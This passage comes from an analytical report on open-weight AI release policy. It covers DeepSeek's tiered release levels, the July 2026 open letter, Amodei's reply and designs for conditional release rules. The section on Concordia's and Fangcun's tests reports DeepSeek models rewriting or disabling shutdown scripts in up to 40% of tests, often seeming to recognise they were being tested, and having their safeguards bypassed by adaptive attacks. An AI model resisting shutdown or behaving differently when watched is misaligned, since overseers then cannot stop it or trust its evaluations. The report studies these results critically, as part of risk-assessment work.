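| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled-access models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the ethics committee |
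| L3 | At or above the leading controlled-access models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

For a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and compares it with the most risk it would accept. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the most detailed account of the policy, lists five things DeepSeek will record when it estimates a risk: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk this model adds, and how much risk has accumulated in total. Recording the total can catch small additions that build up across releases.

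DeepSeek's levels also make clear whether an absolute threshold or the comparison with competitors matters more, which OpenAI left open with gpt-oss. DeepSeek uses the comparison to decide how closely to check a model, but it can't publish the weights of any model that crosses the red line. A model could therefore fail even if a competitor had already published a similar one.

L1 is the weak point in this arrangement. An L1 model doesn't need a red-line analysis, however dangerous the strongest open-weight model already is, and the strongest open-weight model becomes more capable with each new release. DeepSeek has a general rule against releasing any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, but it is less likely to find such a risk in a model that gets only the usual assessment.

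At L2, DeepSeek will give priority to the few safeguards that still work after publication. 程 describes plans to clean the training data and train the model to behave safely, and both measures carry over to the published weights. DeepSeek will also publish information about the model and forbid harmful uses in its licence, which may restrain companies but not criminals. After publication, it will follow research and news about the model and take reports of problems. This can improve the next model but can't fix copies people already have.

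The staging condition is even weaker, since DeepSeek only has to consider staging the release. It could consider giving defenders a two-month head start, decide against it and still meet the condition.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), when the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

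### One invented model in four risk areas

Suppose DeepSeek builds a new model and gives each model a score out of 100 for its dangerous abilities in each area.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled-access model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 71 | 74 | 82 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 60 | 65 | L3 |
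| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 50 | L1 |
| Average | 57 | 59 | 68 | |

On average, the new model is slightly behind the best open-weight model, but it is better at manipulating people than anything else available. DeepSeek catches this because it sets a level in each area. If it used an overall ranking, it would treat the model as L1 and could miss the model's skill at manipulation.

The model still has only one set of weights, so DeepSeek can't publish its chemistry and keep back its skill at manipulation. It needs to satisfy the requirements in all four areas at once:

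1. In chemistry and biology and in loss of control, the model has to pass the usual assessment with DeepSeek's filters off.
2. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis, put strict safeguards in place, consider staging the release and get the committee's approval.
3. For manipulation, it has to document a margin between the remaining risk and the red line. Without that, the weights stay closed, even if everything else is in order.

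DeepSeek might approve the same model for its website, where it can watch for manipulation campaigns and block the accounts behind them. It could also publish an earlier version that scored 58 on manipulation. That version would be L1 for manipulation, and if its other scores were unchanged, only the cyberattack requirements would go beyond the usual assessment.

The new model is at L3 because of a one-point lead, which could easily be chance. The choice of test can matter just as much. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws, which would put it at L3. It was far behind both at building exploits, but well ahead of the other open models, which would put it at L2. DeepSeek would have to decide which result to use for the cyberattack level. It would be more cautious to use the one that gives the higher level, because if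 that level is wrong, DeepSeek has only done an unnecessary analysis.

DeepSeek also has to decide which closed models to include. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so DeepSeek may be unable to test it. If DeepSeek leaves such models out, the best model in the comparison will be weaker, and DeepSeek's models will reach L3 sooner. The policy would then be stricter, but also more likely to hold back a model that is well behind the strongest existing models.

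### Concordia's test of V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out about a week before the policy, gave DeepSeek evidence of how much its own filters matter. DeepSeek had hired Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to test the August version of its open-weight model V4 Pro.

One set of tests involved shutdown scripts, which are short programs that turn a model off. V4 Pro rewrote the script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without additional safeguards, and in 12% with them. Testing only the protected version would have missed most of the problem in the unprotected version, which is the one people download.

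Even 12% is high for an agent that works for long periods. If these rates held in real use and each case were independent, a model that faced five shutdowns would have a 47% chance of rewriting at least one script with safeguards in place, compared with 92% without them.

The rates may not hold in real use, though. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, particularly in the shutdown tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the test as a puzzle and do things that it wouldn't do in a real company's systems.

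Another DeepSeek model behaved similarly in a separate test. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from DeepSeek, tested V4.1 Flash in October. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. This model also often appeared to detect that it was being tested.

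The drop to 2% is encouraging because anyone who runs the model can add such an instruction. An attacker could leave it out. But with loss of control, the person running the model usually wants to be able to turn it off, so a simple precaution that depends on the user's cooperation can still help a lot. DeepSeek could recommend the instruction to everyone who downloads its models, or try to train the same behaviour into the models.

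V4 Pro would probably be L1 in every area. Concordia AI compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found its dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weight models in each one. The US government's CAISI had put the April version about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. V4 Pro could qualify for L1, the least demanding level, despite resisting shutdown in 40% of cases, because the levels depend on a model's abilities relative to others'. DeepSeek would have to address the resistance in its ordinary assessment, which covers tendencies.

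V4 Pro's limited abilities make its resistance less dangerous. It was poor at copying itself, improving itself and acting secretly over long periods, so a person who noticed the altered script could probably stop it. A more capable model with the same tendency would be a much bigger problem.

The safeguards also helped against misuse. When testers adapted their attacks to get around V4 Pro's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional safeguards recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

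Concordia tested the model through an API and could not change the weights. Its results without safeguards therefore show how the model behaves as published. Someone who retrained the model could probably get more dangerous help from it, so the results are a minimum estimate of the misuse risk from an open release.

DeepSeek paid Concordia for the evaluation, which gave Concordia a reason to be lenient if it wanted more work. But they agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia also published results that were embarrassing for DeepSeek, which makes those results easier to believe.

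### DeepSeek's case for openness

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up academic research, support innovation in the economy, and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Organisations can keep their data on their own premises. They can also build defences that suit their needs, which makes society less dependent on any one provider whose system might fail.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July is good evidence for the argument about defence. The argument about inspection is weaker than it looks, because Concordia and Fangcun found through APIs, without the weights, that V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash resisted shutdown. Some other research does need the weights.

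According to 赵, DeepSeek says its policy aims to manage the risks of publishing weights while preserving the value of openness, and does not treat openness itself as a risk. This is a sensible reason not to restrict every open model, since publishing a weak one can do a lot of good and very little harm.

But DeepSeek's own procedure shows that openness can add risk. If DeepSeek approves a model for its website but refuses to publish the weights, only the form of release differs. It would be more accurate to say that openness adds a risk that is sometimes worth taking.

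Deciding when a risk is worth taking also requires estimating the benefit. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy considers what open models do for defenders, but the five items DeepSeek will record for each risk all concern harm. The committee could have a careful estimate of a particular model's dangers and only a general argument for its benefits. That could lead it to publish a model that adds little to what people already have, or to withhold one that hospitals and small security teams badly need.

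### Who approves a release

DeepSeek has set up an AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee to oversee the policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

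People from these teams will know the model well, and some will understand risks that a safety researcher might overlook, but they all work for the company that wants to release it. If each team had one seat, the security team would have one vote in seven. No account of the committee includes its voting rules, so it is unclear whether members worried about safety could block a release that the others wanted.

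ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will keep the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. This should make it harder for someone with a deadline to pressure the testers. The separation doesn't protect the final decision in the same way, because the product team sits on the committee. Meta, by comparison, gave its independent directors a role in reviewing releases.

刘 doubts whether companies will enforce their own promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's commercial interests are large. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was by Fangcun's count the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The committee's first difficult case will probably be a model that customers are already waiting for.

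### What DeepSeek has left undefined

The most important missing detail is how large the safety margin has to be at L3. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. Suppose it drew a red line at a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, and estimated that publishing a model would create a 0.4% chance, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 1.2%. The central estimate is 0.6 percentage points below the line, but the top of the range is above it. Two committees could make opposite decisions about publishing the weights and both say they had followed the policy.

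Exact numbers would be hard to defend because estimates such as Greenblatt's and Righetti's are so far apart. But DeepSeek could say whether the margin must cover the whole plausible range or only the central estimate, so that outsiders know how cautious it intends to be.

Outsiders may also be unable to check the margin. DeepSeek will keep the record internally and has not committed to publishing its full analysis. It promises a model card with each general-purpose release, in which it will confirm that it followed the policy, summarise the test results and give its reasons for the decision. If those reasons are specific, DeepSeek will disclose more than OpenAI did about its thresholds for gpt-oss, but outsiders would learn very little from a sentence saying only that the margin was sufficient.

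Those summaries will include any external evaluations. But 程's account of the policy doesn't mention any requirement to commission one, even at L3, where a mistake would do the most harm. DeepSeek chose to hire Concordia for V4 Pro, but it could skip external evaluation of a stronger model.

The promised explanations also accompany releases, so if DeepSeek decides against releasing a model in any form, the public may never learn that it existed or what the tests found. If DeepSeek offers the model only as a service, people will see that the weights are closed but may not learn why. Other developers would then miss a warning about what their own next models might be able to do. Outsiders also couldn't tell a refusal on safety grounds from a decision to keep the best model for paying customers.

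## The July 2026 open letter and whether praise for openness changes norms

In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations urged the US government not to restrict open models too soon. Their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), presents open weights as good for competition, customers, the country and safety. If enough influential people describe publication this way, developers may come to see it as normal and stop asking whether a particular model is safe to publish. More than four months after the letter, DeepSeek announced that it requires a documented reason before it will publish its most capable models.

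The letter's immediate purpose was narrower. In mid-July Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and had promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The night before the letter came out, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", which means training a model on the output of someone else's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

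### What the signatories argued

The signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and some US military systems. They argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. They also expected competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and said customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories asked for more computing power for startups, as well as shared datasets and testing tools, and opposed "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They defended distillation as a common technique and wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying separately.

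The letter's signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses, and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure or break-in can affect everyone.

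The word "premature" implies that restrictions might be justified later, but the signatories didn't say when. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time a harm is demonstrated, the weights are already public. Zuckerberg's approach to biological weapons two weeks later has the same problem. The letter also doesn't distinguish between models by capability, so its arguments apply equally to a small translation model and to one that can hack into a bank. It discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological weapons, for which the argument that open weights help defenders more than attackers is weakest.

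Still, the letter is less extreme than some critics might think. The signatories opposed prohibition and early restrictions but supported rigorous testing. None of them promised to publish anything, so a company could sign the letter and then withhold a model that did badly in tests.

### Who signed, and when

Reports differ on who organised the letter. Fortune (2026) described a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with coordinating it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. The post had more than 11 million views, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*.

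Most of the leading signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its largest customers among the closed developers are trying to depend on it less. 吕 (2026) writes in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the tools around them. Microsoft rents out computing power and doesn't want to rely on a single model supplier. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in startups that can't afford to train large models. Replit, which sells a programming service built on other companies' models, benefits when those models get cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

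These interests do not make the arguments wrong, and some who signed know the subject well. CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the first 25 signatories. EleutherAI, which signed later, has shown concern about the risks through its work on filtering training data.

Accounts of OpenAI's position conflict because it signed late. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. On 24 July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing from the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed Huang's post that day and said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI, according to 杨, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported the signing a day later. Google had signed too by 27 July, according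 to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia's copy of the letter lists only the original 25 names, but Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

Thinking Machines is not a signatory, although it had published Inkling's weights nine days before the letter came out. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to what it does with its own models.

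### The argument from concentrated power

Critics of open release point out that nobody can recall published weights. Supporters can answer that dependence on a few providers may be just as hard to undo. If two or three companies control all the most capable models, they can decide who uses them, for what purposes and at what price. A government can then control everyone's access by pressuring those companies. In June 2026, as Forlini notes, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. The decision may have been right, but even if it was wrong, Anthropic's customers could not have kept using the models, whereas someone who had downloaded a comparable model could have.

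The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters a second example. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) uses it to argue that openness makes AI safer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Uren quotes the company as saying that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no sensitive data had to leave its machines.

Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, also compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend mostly on how responsibly people use it. This is a good reason to punish misuse, but not to give everyone the same tool. Societies restrict explosives more tightly than hammers because one irresponsible user can do much more damage with explosives.

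Open weights also spread power less evenly than their supporters often suggest. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most hospitals and small businesses that want to use it will have to rent hardware from a cloud company. They can switch cloud companies and keep the same model, which does make them more independent. But some of the model developers' power has passed to the companies that own the hardware, several of which signed the letter.

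The argument from concentrated power may not require developers to publish their best models immediately. A hospital worried about losing access needs a good enough replacement, and last year's model might do. Delayed publication could therefore protect many users from being cut off while giving defenders time to prepare. It would do less for a company whose competitors had the latest model, or for a citizen whose government did. They need something close to the best available, so the argument for publishing powerful models is much stronger in those cases.

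### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Published weights fit this description well, but the same features make a dangerous model hazardous to the public, because the developer can't stop attackers from using it.

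Amodei thought very capable open models could be riskier than closed ones because the developer loses control of them. He still opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do little to reduce the danger.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where he feared a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He thought the US effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines had shown that building a defence would take years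 even if everything went well.

Amodei and the signatories were arguing about different dangers. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can sometimes fix every copy within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. Both sides could be right about their own examples, in which case a policy that treats all open models alike would be wrong for one of those dangers. Amodei had no data showing that attackers would benefit more overall, and he said that testing should settle the question.

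Amodei proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, the last being the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The same tests would not necessarily lead to the same decisions, because a result that is acceptable for a monitored service may be unacceptable for a model anyone can download. Amodei did not say what result should keep a model's weights closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

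Amodei's critics doubted his motives. White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and accused it of wanting to ban whatever makes such models good. Amodei's measures on chips and distillation would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But a company that only wanted protection could more easily have supported the ban or kept quiet while officials considered it.

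### How praise could turn into a default

According to the normalisation argument, a letter like this one could matter even if no official acts on it. Each of the argument's four steps predicts something that outsiders could observe.

| Step | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Praise makes publishing weights look ordinary | Companies that don't join in come under pressure, and over time they publish more |
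| Withholding weights needs a justification | Developers explain why they keep models closed but publish others without explanation |
| Each release becomes a baseline for the next | Developers cite earlier releases as proof that publishing is acceptable, even when the new model is more dangerous |
| Governments cite the practice | Officials protect open models because they are common or valued, whatever the tests find |

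Developers and governments could do all these things for other reasons, such as profit. Evidence for the argument would have to show that praise influenced them.

The letter put pressure on companies to take a public position. Masnick wrote that the absence of the three leading developers "quickly became the story", and that this led OpenAI and Google to sign. Amodei, who also faced pressure to comment, began by denying that he wanted a ban. However, OpenAI was already close to the letter's position. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters the day before the letter came out that "having more models is a good thing".

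Signing a letter also requires much less of a company than releasing a model's weights. OpenAI published no open-weight model between July and early November, and The Decoder reported that it was said to be still lobbying against open weights after signing. The report named no source and may be wrong, but OpenAI's record is consistent with the company having changed its public position more than its conduct. People who worried about AI moving too fast also continued to speak out. Four days after the letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Willison notes that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist.

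Meta resumed open releases in August, but the letter may not have been the cause, since a company that is about to publish a model has good reason to sign a letter against restrictions. Moonshot had already announced a date for Kimi K3's weights and Thinking Machines was testing Inkling-Small for release, so both would probably have published without the letter.

### Do developers still give reasons for publishing?

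The earlier cases suggest that publishing has not become the default, since developers would have little need to defend a default. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Moonshot all gave reasons for publishing and at least some evidence. Z.ai gave reasons both for delaying GLM-5.3 and for eventually releasing it. DeepSeek went furthest by setting conditions in advance. Meta once promised openness as a general policy but now keeps its strongest model closed.

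Some evidence supports the opposite view. Amodei had to explain a position that few people would question in other industries, where companies routinely keep their most valuable products to themselves. But people were already asking developers to justify secrecy in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. That expectation probably comes more from the habits of academic research and open-source software than from recent praise for open weights.

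Earlier releases serve as baselines for later ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models, and Reflection called Beam's contribution to biological risk immaterial compared with what was already available. This part of the normalisation argument has the most evidence, but it can be explained without praise, because once a comparable model is public, another one adds less harm even if everyone disapproved of the first release.

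Normalisation also requires developers to treat earlier releases as permission for riskier ones. GLM-5.3 is the closest example, because Z.ai published it although it was far better at hacking than any other open model. But Z.ai also warned people and gave defenders a two-week head start, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. Two weeks is short, but Z.ai was still more cautious with the more dangerous model.

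### What the US government has done

American policy offers better support for the argument. NTIA was neutral in 2024 and advised the government to monitor open weights without restricting them. A year later, the Trump administration promoted them. According to ETO Agora's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the government should create "a supportive environment for open models", while decisions about release are "fundamentally up to the developer". According to the plan, open models would help businesses with sensitive data and researchers who need access to the weights. They also had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

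In August 2026 the administration went further and left open models out of its testing framework, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). President Trump had signed an order in June that allowed the government to examine certain models up to 30 days before their release, and the White House described the framework to AI companies on 4 August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the voluntary tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models could be included later if their capabilities increase sharply.

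If American open models were too weak to need testing, they didn't need a separate exemption, because a framework that covers only the most advanced models would leave them out anyway. The exemption matters only when an open model is strong enough that the framework would otherwise cover it. Testing before release matters most for such a model, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Officials may intend to end the exemption in time, but they would have to notice the leap in capability before the developer published the weights, and the framework wouldn't require the developer to show them the model.

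The normalisation argument predicts such an exemption, but the letter may have had little to do with it. Forlini cites a report by The Information that the framework was already nearly complete by 28 July. Officials may have decided on the exemption before the letter came out, or they may have added it to satisfy the signatories. The White House did not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily find out which.

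The administration also treated American and Chinese open models very differently, exempting American ones while threatening sanctions against the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes another proposal aimed only at Chinese models. Officials who had come to regard openness itself as normal or good would have had less reason to make this distinction, but it makes sense if they wanted American models to win. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) expresses much the same view in its title, and Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some officials worried about China benefiting from American openness.

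Support for American open models has limits too. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). But the administration had not carried out its main threat by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The letter may have helped prevent that, but so may diplomacy with China or the difficulty of enforcing a ban on files that anyone can copy.

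### Interests as the rival explanation

Commercial and national interests could explain both the praise and the releases. Companies publish weights when it brings them customers, sells their hardware or weakens a competitor, and they describe the benefits to the public because that is more persuasive than describing their own. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, was unusually frank about this in a November 2025 interview that Uren quotes, saying it was "necessary to be open right now" if the company wanted people to use its models. That reason would disappear if overseas customers came to trust Chinese companies' hosted services, however much people had praised openness.

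This explanation fits Meta especially well, since the company became less open once it had models to sell. It also fits the US government's different treatment of American and Chinese developers.

But a company's interests can be used to explain opposite decisions. On 25 July 吕 argued that OpenAI had refused to sign because cheap open models threatened the revenue on which its valuation depended. TechRadar reported the same day that OpenAI had signed. Three days later Forlini suggested that OpenAI's opposition to a ban had a commercial motive, the fear that the government would decide which models companies could offer. Either account may be true, but if a company's interests can explain both signing and not signing, nobody could have used them to predict what it would do.

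Interests and norms can also work together. Nvidia could have lobbied officials in private, but it chose to appeal publicly to competition, safety and national leadership, presumably because it expected this to work. A developer that already wants to publish for commercial reasons will also find it easier if journalists, customers and officials regard the decision as public-spirited. On this account, praise makes publishing easier but doesn't create the wish to publish. This claim is weaker than the normalisation argument but fits the record better.

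The record can't isolate the effect of praise, because too many things happened in the same few weeks. Kimi K3, the threat of sanctions, the attack on Hugging Face and the letter all came in July. A controlled experiment could do better. Researchers could give people who approve AI releases the same test results for an imaginary model and ask whether they would publish its weights. Half would first read a passage from the letter and half a neutral description of open weights. Within each half, some would learn that a competitor had already published a similar model. The results might look like this invented example:

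| Share who would publish | No similar open model exists | A competitor has published one |
|---|---|---|
| After a neutral description | 30% | 60% |
| After the passage from the letter | 35% | 65% |

Here the praise adds 5 percentage points and the competitor's release adds 30, which would suggest that people worried about a drift towards publication should pay more attention to releases than to letters. Such an experiment would be limited because participants face no consequences for an imaginary decision. A norm may also take years of repetition to form, so reading a single passage could have less effect than repeated praise does in practice. Interviews with people who sat on release committees before and after July 2026 would help to address these limits, especially if their companies let researchers see the minutes.

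### Whether to oppose harmless releases

If norms form through repetition, people who fear dangerous releases might want to oppose even early, harmless ones. Otherwise, by the time a dangerous model arrives, publishing may be so routine that nobody can stop it. Supporters of openness apply the same reasoning to restrictions. Catasta told Forlini that a ban on Chinese models would "create an awful precedent", which is a worry about later restrictions as well as the ban itself.

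Greenblatt rejected this strategy in 2025. He objected that campaigners would be taking on a big fight over a demand they only half believed in, for a small and uncertain gain. Open weights are popular, so the fight would also use up political goodwill that campaigners might need for something more important. He was not sure that campaigning against open releases would ever be productive.

The strategy depends on how a campaign against a harmless release changes the chance of stopping a dangerous one later. Suppose that stopping the dangerous release would prevent 1,000 units of harm, and that the campaign's losses in effort, goodwill and forgone benefits equal 10 units. The campaign is worthwhile if it raises the chance of stopping the dangerous release by more than 1 percentage point. But if the harmless model turns out to be harmless, as the campaigners expected, the public may trust them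 less the next time. If the campaign lowers the chance of stopping the dangerous release by 1 point, the total loss is 20 units.

The loss of trust is a real possibility. People still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and Lambert used the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release to argue that those who had warned about Mythos were wrong. There is also an ethical objection, which matters even if the strategy works. Campaigners who call a harmless model dangerous mislead the public, and people who could have used the model lose out.

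Early warnings are easier to defend. A reader who replied to Greenblatt thought it valuable for some people to say in advance that publishing more dangerous models would be a terrible idea, so that they have credibility if something goes wrong. Waiting also makes later restrictions harder to introduce, because every month more businesses build products on free models and so have a reason to oppose them. The letter gained some 245 signatories in ten days, which suggests how many organisations would object if the government acted suddenly.

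People can warn about open models without exaggerating the danger of the current one. Someone could support the release of a small model such as Muse Glimmer and say in the same statement that nobody should publish a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Amodei's distinction between harmless and dangerous open models allows for this position. A warning should also describe the worrying ability, the harm it might lead to and roughly how soon. Rob Wiblin's prediction of a disaster if criminals got Mythos was too vague for anyone to say afterwards exactly what would have confirmed it, which made it easy for Lambert to declare it refuted.

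Developers can also set precedents without opposing harmless releases. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 on safety grounds in August, and less than four months later DeepSeek wrote down conditions under which it would not publish a model at all. Z.ai's example may not have influenced DeepSeek. But both companies regularly published weights and had many users who wanted them to continue. When such a company holds back a model, critics can't easily dismiss it as an enemy of openness, as they did with Anthropic.

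## What a conditional release rule would have to contain

DeepSeek's policy is an early example of a conditional release rule, in which a developer states in advance what tests a model must pass before its weights are published. Earlier releases supply many of the parts a good rule would need.

### The cases compared

| Release or policy | Baseline | Worst-case test | Outside review before release | Safeguards that stay with the weights | Staging | Could the stated rule have led to refusal? |
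|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | What other groups could build | Partners fine-tuned it to write propaganda | Four research institutions | None reported | Four sizes over nine months | No limit stated |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | o3 and Chinese open models | Yes, with scores | Three reviewers of the test method | Trained refusals, less biology data | None | Perhaps, at the High level, but the thresholds are secret |
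| Inkling, July 2026 | Other open models | Yes, without scores | Four organisations | Trained refusals | Smaller model's weights held for two weeks | No result named |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Open and closed models | None reported | Selected security partners | Trained refusals | About two weeks with partners | No result named |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Limits in Meta's framework | None announced | None reported outside Meta's board | Extra safety training | Hosted for about ten weeks | Yes, above the framework's limits |
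| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Closed models at least three months old | Unfiltered version, for hacking only | None reported | Less hacking material in training | Hosted first | Yes, but for hacking only |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Strongest open and leading closed models, plus a red line | Provider's filters off, but no added training reported | Not required | Cleaned data, safety training | Considered at L2 | Yes, if the remaining risk is too high |

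The last column matters most, because a test protects nobody if the developer would publish regardless of the result. Thinking Machines and Z.ai both took real precautions, but neither named a result that would have led it to withhold the weights.

OpenAI ran the most thorough worst-case test and then gave the weights to everyone at once. Z.ai gave some defenders a head start but reported no such test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggested that OpenAI's decision to delay gpt-oss for more testing might set a precedent. So far this has been only partly right, since Thinking Machines is the only later developer in the table that reported fine-tuning its model to be dangerous.

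No developer in the table put a number on how much more good the weights would do than a hosted service.

### Thresholds that drift

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous ability. Under a relative threshold, developers may publish a new model if it scores no more than 3 points above the strongest one already public. Under an absolute threshold, they may not publish anything that scores above 50.

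| Release | Strongest public model before it | New model | Within 3 points? | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 43 | 46 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 46 | 49 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 49 | 52 | Yes | No |

All four developers followed the relative rule, and the fourth added no more than the first. But together they took the public past a limit they might all have thought sensible at the start.

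A small gain on a test can also mean a large increase in harm. If an attack has ten stages and a model completes each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in 35% of attempts. At 95% per stage, it succeeds in 60% of attempts.

A stricter relative rule would forbid any increase over the strongest public model. Developers who followed the rule could not raise the baseline, but one who ignored it could do so for everyone else, perhaps by a lot. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12.8 on the programming test DeepSWE as a preview and 62.7 in its official version. DeepSWE doesn't measure danger, but a similar jump in hacking ability would make a 3-point allowance almost irrelevant.

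DeepSeek's levels can drift too. As ChinaTechNews notes, the company compares each new model with the strongest open one "available at the time". Here is what could happen to an invented model that DeepSeek finishes in January and keeps closed:

| Month | DeepSeek's model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled-access model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 65 | 78 | L3 |
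| March | 80 | 65 | 88 | L2 |
| May | 80 | 83 | 90 | L1 |

By May the model needs only the usual assessment, although it is as dangerous as it was in January and nobody has repaired any computers.

The change from March to May makes some sense, because attackers can now download something better. The change from January to March is harder to defend. A competitor launched a stronger model as a monitored service, which gave attackers much less than a download would, yet DeepSeek no longer has to document a safety margin. It would still have to carry out a red-line analysis at L2, and its general ban on unacceptable risk would apply at every level. A simple fix would be to require that analysis for every model above a fixed score, however well other models do. DeepSeek could then lower the requirement only after showing that the remaining risk had fallen.

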